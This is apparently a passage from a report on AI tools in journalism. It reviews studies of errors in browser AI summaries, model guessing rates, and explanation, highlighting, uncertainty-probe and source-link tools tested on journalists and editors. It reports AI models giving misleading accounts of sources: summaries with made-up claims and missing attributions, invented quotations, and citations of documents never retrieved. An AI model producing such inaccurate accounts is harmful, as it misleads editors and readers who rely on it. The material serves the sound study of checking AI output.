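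Xia and colleagues had the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. They used GPT-5.5 to split the 41,331 summaries into sentences and label whether the article supported each one. Its labels matched human labels for 94 per cent of a sample of 880 sentences. On average, the article contradicted 2.5 per cent of a summary's sentences, and another 14.7 per cent contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted.

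The two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

| | EBU and BBC | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find sources and answer a question | Summarise one open article |
| Period | May and June 2025 | February and March 2026 |
| Grader | Journalists | GPT-5.5, tested against human labels |
| What they graded | A whole answer | One sentence at a time |
| What counted against it | A significant fault, including poor sourcing | Any fact the article did not support |

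An assistant that searches for sources can pick a bad one, whereas a browser summarises the open page. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes an answer in which Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Copilot had cited a 2023 article accurately, but Sweden joined in 2024. The journalists counted this as an error, but a summary of the old article would have passed a test of whether the article supported it. Conversely, one browser summary contained a sentence that counted as unsupported because it added that two stock market indices were Indian, which was true but not in the article.

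### From sentences to summaries

Grading by the sentence makes a tool look better than grading by the answer, because one bad sentence is enough to spoil an answer. Suppose each sentence has an 82.8 per cent chance of being fully supported, whatever the sentences around it are like. The chance that all five sentences of a short summary are supported is:

0.828⁵ ≈ 0.39

About 61 per cent of such summaries would therefore contain at least one unsupported sentence. That sounds worse than the EBU and BBC's figure of 45 per cent, although it comes from the more reassuring study.

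The real summaries in the sample were longer, averaging nearly ten sentences, and at that length the same calculation predicts that only 15 per cent would be fully supported. The actual figures were 42.1 per cent for Comet, 25.3 per cent for Edge and 12.1 per cent for Chrome, an average of 26.5 per cent. Variation in summary length may explain part of the difference, but errors also tend to cluster, which leaves more summaries free of errors than the calculation predicts. Hagar and colleagues saw the same pattern, with an average of four hallucinations in each faulty Gemini answer. An editor who finds one error in a draft therefore has good reason to check the rest more closely.

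The ranking of the browsers also depends on whether sentences or whole summaries are counted. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3 per cent compared with Comet's 83.4, but Comet produced many more summaries without a fault. The second measure matters more to a newsroom that wants to publish summaries unedited, though one that checks every sentence anyway might prefer Edge.

Many of the unsupported sentences would do little harm. The researchers examined 90 summaries by hand and found 163 faulty sentences. In 38 of these, the model had added accurate background or used text from elsewhere on the page, and in one it had corrected a mistake in the article. Nine sentences, each in a different summary, contained made-up claims, so one summary in ten was affected.

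The largest group was 51 attribution errors, and another 37 sentences overstated or overinterpreted the article. Together these make up 54 per cent of the faults, which supports the finding in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* on a different task and with newer models. In one example, the article attributed a forecast of about 200 immigration agents in Chicago to a single rights advocate, but the summary also attributed it to local officials. Xia and colleagues regard most of the inaccuracies as relatively minor. That may be fair for someone skimming the news in a browser, but a newspaper that made the same error would have to correct it.

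Checking each sentence of a summary for support will not reveal a change of emphasis. One article reported that firefighters had a fire under control before explaining how it had started. The summaries reversed the order, and the model that rated emotional tone scored them higher for fear. All three browsers also toned down articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles critical of them, with averages of 41 and 23 per cent respectively. The researchers think this is at least partly because praise often lies in the framing, which is easily dropped from a summary, while criticism often consists of substantive points that a summary has to include. An editor would have to compare the whole summary with the whole article to decide whether the change was fair.

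### How often models guess

The assistants in the EBU and BBC study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, so a refusal would rarely have prompted a reporter using them for research to look elsewhere.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience that measures how often models guess when they don't know. It asks factual questions and lets the model decline. The company's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly:

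guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined questions)

The three lowest guessing rates on the company's list are 1, 12 and 13 per cent, but a model that answers many questions correctly can have a much higher one. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1, running at maximum effort, answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and had a net score of 43. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model got about 24 per cent wrong and declined 9 per cent. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it either got wrong or declined, was therefore 24/33, or about 73 per cent. Of the answers it gave, 24 in 91, or about 26 per cent, were wrong.

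That second figure is more useful to a reporter who has an answer in front of her, while the guessing rate is more useful for predicting what a model will do with an obscure question, such as a councillor's age. A model with a low guessing rate may still know little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has a rate of 1 per cent because it almost always declines when it can't give the right answer.

The net score subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, so a model scores higher by declining than by answering wrongly. Kalai and colleagues had complained that most tests reward guessing. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' results and makes scores hard to compare over time. The test measures what models do when they lack a fact, so it can't predict how faithfully they will summarise a transcript. A newsroom would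 need to test that with its own documents.

### Measuring what editors miss

The best way to measure how well editors find a model's errors would be to plant errors in AI-written drafts and count how many working journalists catch. No published experiment seems to have done this as of 2026. The studies by Shaw and Nave come close, since they deliberately made AI answers wrong, but they did not test editors checking copy. Russell and colleagues looked for hallucinated claims in published newspaper articles, but they could not know how many such claims editors had already removed.

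An experiment that plants errors in drafts for editors to find would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell half of the editors that a colleague wrote the draft and the other half that a model did, to see whether they check the two differently. The planted errors should include missing attributions and overconfident claims as well as wrong dates, because an editor who finds every wrong date may still miss most of the overconfident claims. Researchers could also give only some editors the source documents, to measure how much verification adds to an ordinary read.

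A newsroom can make a rough estimate without planting anything. Two editors check the same drafts separately, and the newsroom compares their lists. If the first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ a × b / c

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one editor finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain.

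The formula assumes that an error one editor misses is no harder than average for the other to find. That is unlikely for a plausible claim with its attribution missing, which both editors may well overlook. More than four errors therefore probably remain, and the editors would catch more of them if one worked from the transcript and the other knew the council.

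## Explanations of a classifier's verdict, tested on journalists

Having two editors check every draft is expensive. A tool that explains its output would be cheaper, because an editor might recognise a wrong verdict by the bad reasons given for it. Researchers have built such explanations for classifiers that rate the reliability of news articles, and a few teams have tested them on working journalists.

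### Scores for single words

Suppose a classifier puts the chance that a story is unreliable at 40 per cent for an average headline, but at 85 per cent for "Insider says mayor secretly agreed library sale". Feature attribution, which scores each word by its contribution to the output, might divide the 45 extra points like this (the numbers are made up):

| Insider | says | mayor | secretly | agreed | library | sale |
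|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +22 | +5 | −3 | +18 | +2 | −5 | +6 |

The simplest way to calculate such scores is to delete a word and measure how much the output changes. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the text and fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs. SHAP averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, which makes the scores add up exactly, as they do here. Deep Taylor Decomposition works backwards from the output, dividing it up layer by layer until it reaches the words.

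An editor can see from the scores that this classifier relied mainly on "insider" and "secretly", but not why it learned to. Stories with anonymous sources may really have been less reliable in its training data, or one gossip site may have used the word often. The editor also can't tell from the scores whether the mayor agreed to the sale, since the classifier didn't check any council records. If the sale is real, the verdict is wrong even if the scores accurately show which words led to it.

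Scores can also mislead an editor about the classifier itself. Suppose it flags any headline that contains "insider" or "secretly", and a headline contains both. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. A method that deletes one word at a time would therefore give both words a score of zero, even though the classifier flagged the headline because of them.

### Twenty-five tabloid journalists

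Brandl, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Evaluating Deep Taylor Decomposition for Reliability Assessment in the Wild*, tested word scores on 25 professional journalists. All worked for a tabloid at the same media house and had to judge the reliability of celebrity news every day.

The researchers trained RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, on celebrity stories labelled reliable or unreliable. They then asked the journalists to judge 80 other stories from the same collection. Some journalists saw only the article, some also saw the model's verdict and confidence, and some saw all of this plus coloured highlights based on Deep Taylor Decomposition.

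| Display | Wrong judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Article alone | 31% | 45.8 seconds |
| With verdict and confidence | 25% | 49.2 seconds |
| With verdict, confidence and highlights | 22% | 48.6 seconds |

Journalists decided faster with the highlights than with the display of verdict and confidence, and faster still with the article alone. None of the differences in time was significant, although the paper's summary says the highlights led to faster decisions.

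Brandl and colleagues chose the articles so that the model was wrong about half of them, which means a journalist who accepted every verdict would also have been wrong half the time. The journalists must therefore have rejected many of the bad verdicts while benefiting from some of the good ones. The researchers don't give separate error rates for the articles the model got right and wrong, which is the comparison an editor would most want to see.

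It is also uncertain whether the highlights added anything. Each display received at least 240 judgments. If the judgments were independent, a difference at least as large as the one between 25 and 22 per cent would arise by chance about four times in ten. The overall fall from 31 to 22 per cent is harder to attribute to chance.

Only journalists with less than three years' experience benefited from the model's feedback, which seemed to make the more experienced ones perform worse. This result is tentative because splitting 25 people into groups leaves few in each, but Brandl and colleagues cite an earlier study of a trivia game in which generally only novices gained from such explanations. An experienced reporter has her own ways of recognising a dubious story, and feedback that is wrong half the time could easily lead her to abandon a correct judgment.

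Most of the journalists called the verdict and confidence "useful" or "very useful". But most rated the version with highlights "not useful" or "rarely useful", even though they made slightly fewer errors with it. One wrote that the highlighted words sometimes seemed random. Several said the model biased their own assessments.

These journalists judged reliability by reading and could not phone a publicist or look for the original interview. Even with the best display, they misjudged more than one article in five.

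### Explanations that journalists liked

In a larger German experiment, journalists liked the explanations but did not become more accurate. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked participants to rate the truthfulness of eight news items from fact-checking sites, first alone and then with help from what looked like an AI system. People had in fact prepared the system's ratings and explanations in advance, so the experiment tested roughly the best explanations a future tool might offer.

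There were three versions:

- **Rating only**: the item with its source and date, and the system's truthfulness score.
- **Highlights**: the same, with claims worth checking marked in yellow, emotional language in cyan, and a grade for how difficult the text was to read.
- **Written explanation**: the score with a short text explaining why the item was true or false.

The researchers deliberately mislabelled two of the eight items, one true and one fake, so the system was right 75 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers improved from 73 to 82 per cent when they saw its output, and with the written explanations they did about as well as the journalists. The journalists did not improve significantly, going from 88 to 89 per cent, and it made no difference which version they had.

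That average hides some harm. Both groups became less accurate on the two mislabelled items after seeing the system's output, although the journalists followed it less often than the crowdworkers did. If the journalists lost ten percentage points on each of those items, they would have needed to gain only about five points on each of the other six to finish one point ahead overall. At those rates, a system that was wrong more than about a third of the time would make them less accurate. A newsroom that looks only at a tool's average results could miss this harm.

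The journalists nevertheless rated both kinds of explanation as significantly more useful than the bare score. They also found the system easier to understand with explanations and, in the final questionnaire, trusted it more. At the tabloid, by contrast, journalists disliked the highlights but did slightly better with them. A newsroom that chose a tool by asking its staff which one they found helpful could therefore reject one that reduces errors or adopt one that doesn't. It would learn more by counting staff errors on old stories it already knows to be true or false, including some that the tool gets wrong.

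*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment as the 2024 paper, with matching test statistics, so it is not a second source for these findings. It gives the number of participants as 406, including journalists, but then describes the age and education of 433. The 2024 paper shows that 433 people passed the screening questions, of whom 406 were crowdworkers and 27 were journalists. The later paper adds that accuracy varied most among people who read the written explanations, and that about 69 per cent of the answers to an open question about judging reliability mentioned the source's reputation, which none of the explanations was designed to assess.

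The evidence on journalists is limited because only seven to ten of them used each version. They also had little room to improve on 88 per cent. Larger groups and harder items might have shown a small benefit.

### One set of scores, two pictures

For *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim (2023) recruited 180 Americans online and showed them 12 political headlines, half of them true, each with a verdict from an automated fact-checker. One group of 30 saw only the verdict. The other five groups also saw a mocked-up explanation: LIME, SHAP, a map of the model's "attention" to each word, comments from social media, or excerpts from other news articles.

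Only SHAP significantly raised agreement with the fact-checker, from 3.24 to 3.49 on a four-point scale. Both LIME and SHAP made people's judgments more alike. None of the explanations changed how willing people were to share a story.

The mock-ups of SHAP and the attention map used the same underlying scores, but people who saw the attention map agreed with the fact-checker no more than those who had no explanation, averaging 3.21. Lim suggests that SHAP was more convincing because its colours showed which words counted towards "true" and which towards "false", whereas the attention map used a single shade. If so, the graphics persuaded people, and they could presumably also persuade an editor to accept a wrong verdict. The experiment can't show whether they would, because Lim measured agreement by comparing people's answers with the truth, which assumes the fact-checker is always right.

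An explanation might at least help people understand how a classifier behaves. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, tested this on their own system by asking crowdworkers to guess its verdict on a story before revealing it. People who had been using attention maps guessed correctly 54.65 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Those with a fuller set of explanations, which also covered related articles and their sources, were right 62.20 per cent of the time.

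The group with attention maps did even worse than people who had seen no explanations. The paper calls this a negative effect, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the maps didn't help people predict the system's decisions. The group had still learned what the system looked at, since 63.5 per cent of them mentioned keywords when they described how it worked, compared with 17.9 per cent of people without explanations.

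Attention maps also made people trust the system less. They agreed with about half of its verdicts, compared with about 70 per cent in the other groups. Mohseni and colleagues consider this a healthy reaction to a system that relied on keywords. I think they are partly right, but this group estimated the system's accuracy at only 46 per cent, when it was right on three stories in every four. An explanation that makes an editor doubt every verdict is only slightly better than one that makes her believe them all, because she needs to doubt the wrong ones in particular.

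### Old models and mock-ups

Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, ran an online study in July 2024 with 344 members of the public. Participants read a discussion of vaccines in which a system had flagged two of the six comments as disinformation. One group saw only the flags, another could open an explanation, and a third got the explanation with a confidence score. The explanations did not make the system easier to understand or use, and did not increase trust. Agreement with the flags fell from a median of 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

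None of these studies tested a language model from 2025 or 2026, and some did not test a trained model at all.

| Study | Participants | What gave the verdicts | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohseni and colleagues, 2020 | 201 crowdworkers | Four small models combined | 1 in 4 |
| Brandl and colleagues, 2022 | 25 journalists | RoBERTa-Large | 1 in 2 |
| Lim, 2023 | 180 crowdworkers | Mock-up | Treated as always right |
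| Schmitt and colleagues, 2024 | 406 crowdworkers, 27 journalists | Simulation | 1 in 4 |
| Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025 | 344 members of the public | Prototype | No wrong verdicts reported |

The error rates are out of date, as a current model would probably be wrong about far fewer gossip stories than the tabloid's was. But the findings about people may hold up better. If anything, a more accurate classifier makes the editor's task harder, because she has to stay alert for errors that come up once in 50 items rather than once in two. Current models can also write fluent explanations of their own verdicts, much like the human-written ones in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment. Those human-written explanations made the crowdworkers more accurate overall but also led some to accept wrong ratings.

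### What fact-checkers ask for

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) asked ten fact-checking professionals from five continents what they would want an automated tool to explain, and their answers had little to do with explanations that shade words in the text.

Most of all, the journalists wanted evidence they could check. They preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official data, and wanted to know which part of a document the tool had relied on. Automated fact-checkers tend to use Wikipedia or news reports instead, partly because primary sources are harder to process.

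They also wanted the tool to describe its steps in terms a journalist would recognise, such as which posts it had searched, over what period and with which keywords. One American trainer recalled a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper about deep learning. She appreciated the openness but could not understand the paper. Fact-checkers publish their working so that readers can repeat it, and some avoid paid tools for that reason.

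Several of the fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues did not understand the confidence scores they were already getting. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish fact-checker said a score of 70 per cent alone would make him more sceptical, but that a reason for the doubt would be "amazing", for example that a report was by a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. When evidence is missing, the interviewees contact an expert, and Warren and colleagues conclude that a tool should identify what is missing so that fact-checkers know whom to ask.

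For the headline about the library sale, such an explanation might include three details: the tool searched six months of council agendas and found one item on the library, the minutes of that meeting were not online, and the only source for a secret agreement was an unnamed person. An editor could act on each by reading the agenda item, asking the council for the minutes and asking the reporter who the source is. She could do all this without trusting the classifier, and she might not need its verdict at all.

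These are still only preferences, and the German journalists preferred explanations that did not help them. In Lim's experiment, excerpts from news articles did not significantly raise agreement with correct verdicts, which is some evidence against the idea. But those participants were members of the public rating a headline from a few short excerpts, whereas a fact-checker would follow the evidence back to its source. Her ability to verify the claim herself is a stronger reason to give her evidence than her stated preference for it. Whether evidence helps journalists is worth testing in the same way that Brandl and colleagues tested the highlights.

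The interviewees cared much less about explanations when a tool only suggested claims to check. They thought mistakes at that stage did little damage, and they could compare several tools. A Nigerian journalist had worked out by observation that one such tool picked out figures and words such as "highest" and "best". The interviewees' attitude is reasonable for false alarms, but too relaxed about the claims a tool never suggests.

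### Whether newsrooms use explanation tools

News organisations seem to make little use of explanation algorithms, at least when recommending articles, which is one common use of AI. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers who work on article recommendation systems at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*. No organisation explicitly reported using an explanation algorithm for any purpose. One interviewee thought the engineers on the team "probably use everything", including feature attribution, but did not know.

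Most interviewees looked for errors by hand. An engineer might pick a few readers and check what the system had recommended to them, or compare one reader's behaviour with that of similar readers. One interviewee doubted that any method could catch everything that could go wrong, but said it would be great to know of one. The usual reasons for not adopting explanations were a lack of time, awkward data systems and more urgent projects. A few interviewees also doubted that readers wanted explanations. One engineer said that in the system's first year only one person, a student, had asked how the recommendations worked.

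Three organisations had internal dashboards that showed editors what the system recommended and how varied the selection was. One data scientist described a recommender that linked a story about arson attacks at a synagogue to an article on Holocaust Memorial Day. The editors objected that the pairing might be inappropriate. They could tell this from the two headlines, without knowing which words had led the system to link the stories.

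This suggests that seeing the output clearly is often more useful to an editor than knowing how the model produced it. But mistakes matter less in recommending articles than in judging whether a story is true, and some engineers might be using methods that their colleagues did not mention. The interviews also didn't cover political labels, so they don't show whether anyone at the *Los Angeles Times* can inspect the model behind Insights.

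### Shortcuts, new staff and disputed labels

Word scores are most convincing as a tool for the people who build a classifier. When Brandl and colleagues added up the scores across their test articles, they found the model very sensitive to punctuation, such as misplaced commas, and to first names without surnames. These are shortcuts, patterns that happened to go with unreliable stories in the training data but don't make a story unreliable. An engineer can recognize this fault after seeing commas shaded in hundreds of articles, whereas a journalist who sees one shaded comma in a single article will probably think the highlights are random.

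The scores only suggest that the commas affect the verdicts, but the engineer can check by correcting the commas and running the same articles again. If the verdicts change, the classifier needs better training data. In a newsroom, a filter with that shortcut could reject good information from people who write poor English. The tabloid journalists were open to the same mistake, since several of them named bad grammar as their main sign of an unreliable story, apart from details such as the source. Kareem and colleagues also see internal debugging as the main use for explanations in news organisations, though most of their interviewees still debugged by hand.

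Explanations could plausibly also help train new staff, given which journalists improved at the tabloid. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that they could teach fact-checkers to recognise new forms of manipulation before guidelines exist. But neither team tested whether people judged better after the explanations were removed. Trainees could also learn the classifier's errors and start to distrust stories with misplaced commas. An experienced editor could reduce that risk by going through the highlights with trainees and asking which ones would justify a phone call.

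Explanations can also help someone contest a label. A columnist who objects to being labelled "center-left" has little to dispute if the newspaper gives no reasons. If the scores showed that the label depended mostly on the word "Trump", she could point out that conservatives criticise him too. This may partly explain the fall in agreement that Bezzaoui and colleagues measured, since people who can read the reasons for a verdict can dispute them. Two of Lim's participants warned that people who learn how a classifier weighs words can reword their posts to get past it. A public relations firm could do the same with press releases, so a newsroom has good reason to keep its filter's scores private. Showing a columnist the scores for her own column is much less risky.

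She could use the scores to get a second look, but they can't show whether the label is right. A column that the classifier labelled center-left because of one name may still be center-left, so an editor has to read it and decide.

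## Confidence marks, source links and readings of a model's internals

Word scores explain a verdict on a whole article, but an editor with a machine-written draft needs to know which sentences to check. Some tools mark doubtful passages, and others link each claim to a source or have a second model read the draft. Researchers can also read some of a model's internals, but this has so far been of little use to editors.

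### Twenty more answers

A model tends to repeat facts it has learned well, whereas its guesses vary. The leading open model that gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday was plainly guessing, and anyone who saw all three answers could tell. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, turn this into a score for each claim in a text:

1. The model writes its main answer, then 20 more answers to the same question with more randomness in the choice of words.
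2. A second model splits the main answer into single claims, such as the year of a prize.
3. For each claim, the second model decides whether each of the 20 answers supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. The claim's uncertainty is the share of contradictions among the answers that take a position.

u = contradictions / (contradictions + supports)

Suppose the main draft of the library story gives the vote as 7–2. Four of the 20 other drafts agree, 12 give a different result and four leave the vote out. The uncertainty is then 12/16, or 0.75, and the editor would see the vote highlighted. Neither model has compared the draft with the transcript, so the score measures only how consistent the drafts are.

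Writing 20 extra drafts to check one is slow and uses a lot of computing power. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that works on a model's internal activity. While a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word fragment. The probe takes these numbers from three layers around the middle of the network, finds the claims, and predicts the score each would have received from the 20 extra drafts. This adds less than 3 per cent to the time the model takes to write the text.

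Each model needs its own probe, and running it requires access to the model's internals. A newsroom has that access if it runs an open model on its own computers. Only OpenAI could run a probe on ChatGPT.

### Falsehoods that don't vary

If a model makes the same false claim in all 20 answers, the claim gets an uncertainty of zero. To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues had five people check 2,000 claims by Qwen3-14B, a small open model, against outside sources. Overall, 18.6 per cent of the claims were false.

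| Uncertainty from the 20 answers | Claims | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 and above | 169 | 87.6% |

The score contains useful information. If a tool marked every claim whose uncertainty was at least 0.5, it would mark 291 claims, and about 78 per cent of them would be false. Of the other 1,709 claims, 8.6 per cent (about 147) were also false. An editor who checked only the marked claims would therefore miss about 39 per cent of the false ones.

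Marking everything from 0.2 upwards would reduce that to about 24 per cent, but she would have to check 438 claims instead of 291. This seems worthwhile for a newspaper, since a needless check takes a few minutes and a missed error may lead to a correction.

The probe takes less computation than generating 20 answers, but it performs somewhat worse. When Zhang and colleagues set aside the 20 per cent of claims that the probe rated most uncertain, 10.5 per cent of the remaining claims were false. These made up about 45 per cent of all the false claims. The researchers trained the probe to predict scores calculated from the 20 answers, so it had little opportunity to learn about falsehoods that the answers share. A model's internal activity may still contain signs of uncertainty that never appear in its answers, as they suggest.

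A larger current model would make fewer errors than Qwen3-14B. It is harder to guess whether the errors that remained would vary between answers.

These results also come from questions that the model answered from memory, whereas a newsroom mostly wants a draft that stays faithful to a document. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 measures of uncertainty on both kinds of task, using three older small models. Many measures separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well when the models gave short answers from memory, but most did little better than chance when the models had to rely on a supplied document. For one model, answer length predicted hallucinations better than any of the 46 measures. 85 per cent of its longest answers contained a hallucination, compared with 27 per cent of its shortest.

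Part of the reason may be that a model can consistently state something the document doesn't contain. If it learned in training that the library opened in 1962, all 20 drafts may include the date, although nobody mentioned it at the meeting. They may also all state a councillor's estimate of £80,000 in savings as a fact. Missing attributions were among the most common faults in the summaries that Xia and colleagues examined, and comparing drafts would be a poor way to find them.

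### What people do with unmarked text

Zhang and colleagues warn that readers of a partly highlighted text may assume that the rest has passed a check. An experiment by Mei, Liu and colleagues (*U-Lens*, 2026) provides some evidence for this. They asked 18 people aged 18 to 26 to check long AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate, and allowed only five checks per text.

Each participant used two versions of the tool. One labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, picked out specific details, ranked them and explained what might be wrong with each, such as a mix-up between two locations. Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages with no error when they had the plain labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29.

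They reached the right conclusion about their findings in 72.5 per cent of checks with U-Lens and 62.5 per cent with the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Several participants said they had paid less attention to unmarked text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages. The main results measure wasted checks rather than errors left in the text, so they don't show whether U-Lens made the finished texts more accurate. The researchers also excluded texts that were nearly free of errors, as a newsroom's drafts often will be. It is harder to find something worth marking in such drafts.

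### Highlights that made wrong answers convincing

Highlights can also show where a claim comes from. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to mark the key facts in a question and then mark the same facts wherever the answer used them. A reader could match the colours to see what the answer was based on. The researchers gave 63 university students up to two minutes to judge whether each answer to an arithmetic or reading question was correct. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

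| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right judgments on correct answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Right judgments on incorrect answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With the highlights, students were about a quarter faster but accepted 45 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 per cent without them. If about half of the students saw each version, the small improvement on correct answers could be due to chance, but the worse results on wrong answers probably aren't.

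Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are right much more often than wrong, so highlights should still improve people's accuracy overall. By their figures, this holds as long as fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But overall accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a good answer and accepting a bad one. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. Without highlights, readers would reject about 19 of the 90 good answers and accept about 2.8 of the bad ones. With highlights, they would reject only about 14 good answers but accept about 4.5 bad ones.

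With the highlights, there were fewer mistakes in total, but over 60 per cent more errors got through. An editor loses a few minutes if she wrongly doubts a sentence, but she may have to answer to a press council if she wrongly trusts one. The highlights would therefore leave her worse off unless she used the time they saved to check the sources.

### Search results next to an answer

Search results, unlike highlights, give the reader information from outside the model. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 American adults rated the accuracy of AI answers from 1 to 5. Each person saw nine answers to general questions, of which three were accurate, three had a minor hallucination and three had a major one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran the searches themselves.

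| Average accuracy rating | No results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results worked better than the highlights, making people more sceptical of false answers without making them doubt accurate ones. People rated accurate answers 0.32 points higher than answers with minor hallucinations when they had no search results, 0.62 points higher when they were given results, and 0.74 points higher when they searched for themselves.

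People rated minor hallucinations above the middle of the scale, even though the search results included a correct answer about nine times in ten. Those who ran their own searches were more confident in their ratings of accurate answers than those who received the results automatically, but were no better at detecting hallucinations.

People who saw search results rated the AI lower, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55. A developer that makes its model's errors easier to find may therefore have less satisfied customers.

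None of these participants took part as editors. Editors have more practice in doubting a text and know their own subjects, but they work to deadlines and may have read 20 other drafts that day. The answers to the questions were also easy to find on Google. If only one newspaper covered the library meeting, a search for the vote would find nothing, or would find that newspaper's own mistake.

### A chain from claim to document

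In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) present a search tool they built for investigative reporters. The tool records every search and gives each claim a code that links to an exact passage in the reporter's documents. It doesn't explain the model's reasoning, which they think may be impossible to make understandable. A reporter who doubts a figure can read the linked passage without knowing why the model chose it.

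The tool runs small open models on an ordinary laptop, so confidential documents never leave the newsroom. A model first summarises the collection and plans five to seven lines of inquiry. For each one, it searches the documents and writes a report with codes. It then merges the reports into a briefing. The process usually takes two to three hours.

The researchers tried it on 64 documents about AI's environmental impact and 292 about Donald Trump's golf course near Aberdeen. With two of the three models, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, every code in the search reports led to a real passage. But in the environmental reports, the cited passages did not directly support 5 per cent of Qwen's claims and 8 per cent of GPT-OSS's. GPT-OSS also referred to documents it had never retrieved, which the researchers think came from its training. It did so much less often with the golf course papers, a subject that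 was probably rare in its training data. A model may therefore be least faithful to its sources on familiar subjects, where a reporter might expect it to do best.

Errors in the search reports passed into the briefing because nothing in the process corrected them. The last step also added new errors, so a reporter who had checked all of the reports would still have had to check the briefing. In the briefing on the golf course, Qwen, the most reliable of the models, added two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation that were not in its reports.

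### What a source link proves

A working source link proves that the passage exists and shows the editor where to find it, but it doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim. The table lists four ways a draft about the library could go wrong even if every link works.

| Draft | Linked passage | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 7–2 | The clerk announces a 6–3 vote | The passage contradicts the claim |
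| Closing the library will save £80,000 a year | A councillor estimates a saving of £80,000 | The attribution is missing |
| Residents opposed the closure | One resident objects | The claim is too broad |
| The library has 4,000 members | A report from 2019 gives that figure | The source is out of date |

An editor who opens the link will notice the wrong vote immediately. She could easily miss the other three faults, because the passage contains the figure or opinion she is looking for. A link also leads to only one place, so if the council's treasurer disputed the £80,000 an hour later in the meeting, the editor would have to find that part of the recording herself.

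Links are most useful for quotations. Ordinary software can check, without a language model, whether the words inside quotation marks appear in the linked passage. If Ars Technica had required a link to Shambaugh's blog for each of his quotations, this test would have caught the invented ones. The test doesn't show whether a genuine quotation is out of context or attributed to the wrong person. But it takes less than a second and works however tired the reporter is, so there seems to be little reason for a newsroom that uses language models to go without it.

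The other checks depend on somebody opening the link, and the head of responsible AI at Czech Television observed that people easily skip that step. An editing system could automatically show the source passage beside the sentence, which would at least remove the need to click.

### A second model as the editor's assistant

Newsrooms can also ask another model to criticise the draft. In *syntaktis*, Teichholtz, Gero and Glassman (2024) used a version of GPT-4 to look for seven ethical problems in news articles, such as missing context, unexplained anonymous sources and beliefs stated as facts, and to flag sensational or biased words. The researchers did not ask it to check accuracy, because models hallucinate.

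Fourteen student journalists each edited half of their own article with the tool. They fully agreed with 64 per cent of its comments on sentences and partly agreed with another 25 per cent. Their average satisfaction was 4.36 out of 5 for the half edited with the tool and 3.86 for the other half. Ten said they would prefer to edit with the tool, and the other four were unsure.

Two professional editors then assessed the tool's comments on four published articles. Each agreed at least partly with 75 per cent of the comments on sentences. For single words, one editor fully agreed with 48 per cent of the flags and the other with 79 per cent, so some of the tool's apparent errors were matters of taste.

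The researchers also planted errors in two short articles of their own and ran the tool ten times on each. It found 10 of the 12 planted problems with sentences. In one article it flagged 11 of 12 planted words, along with about a dozen others. An editor would have had to check about twice as many highlighted words as necessary, though she could have dismissed most of the extra ones quickly.

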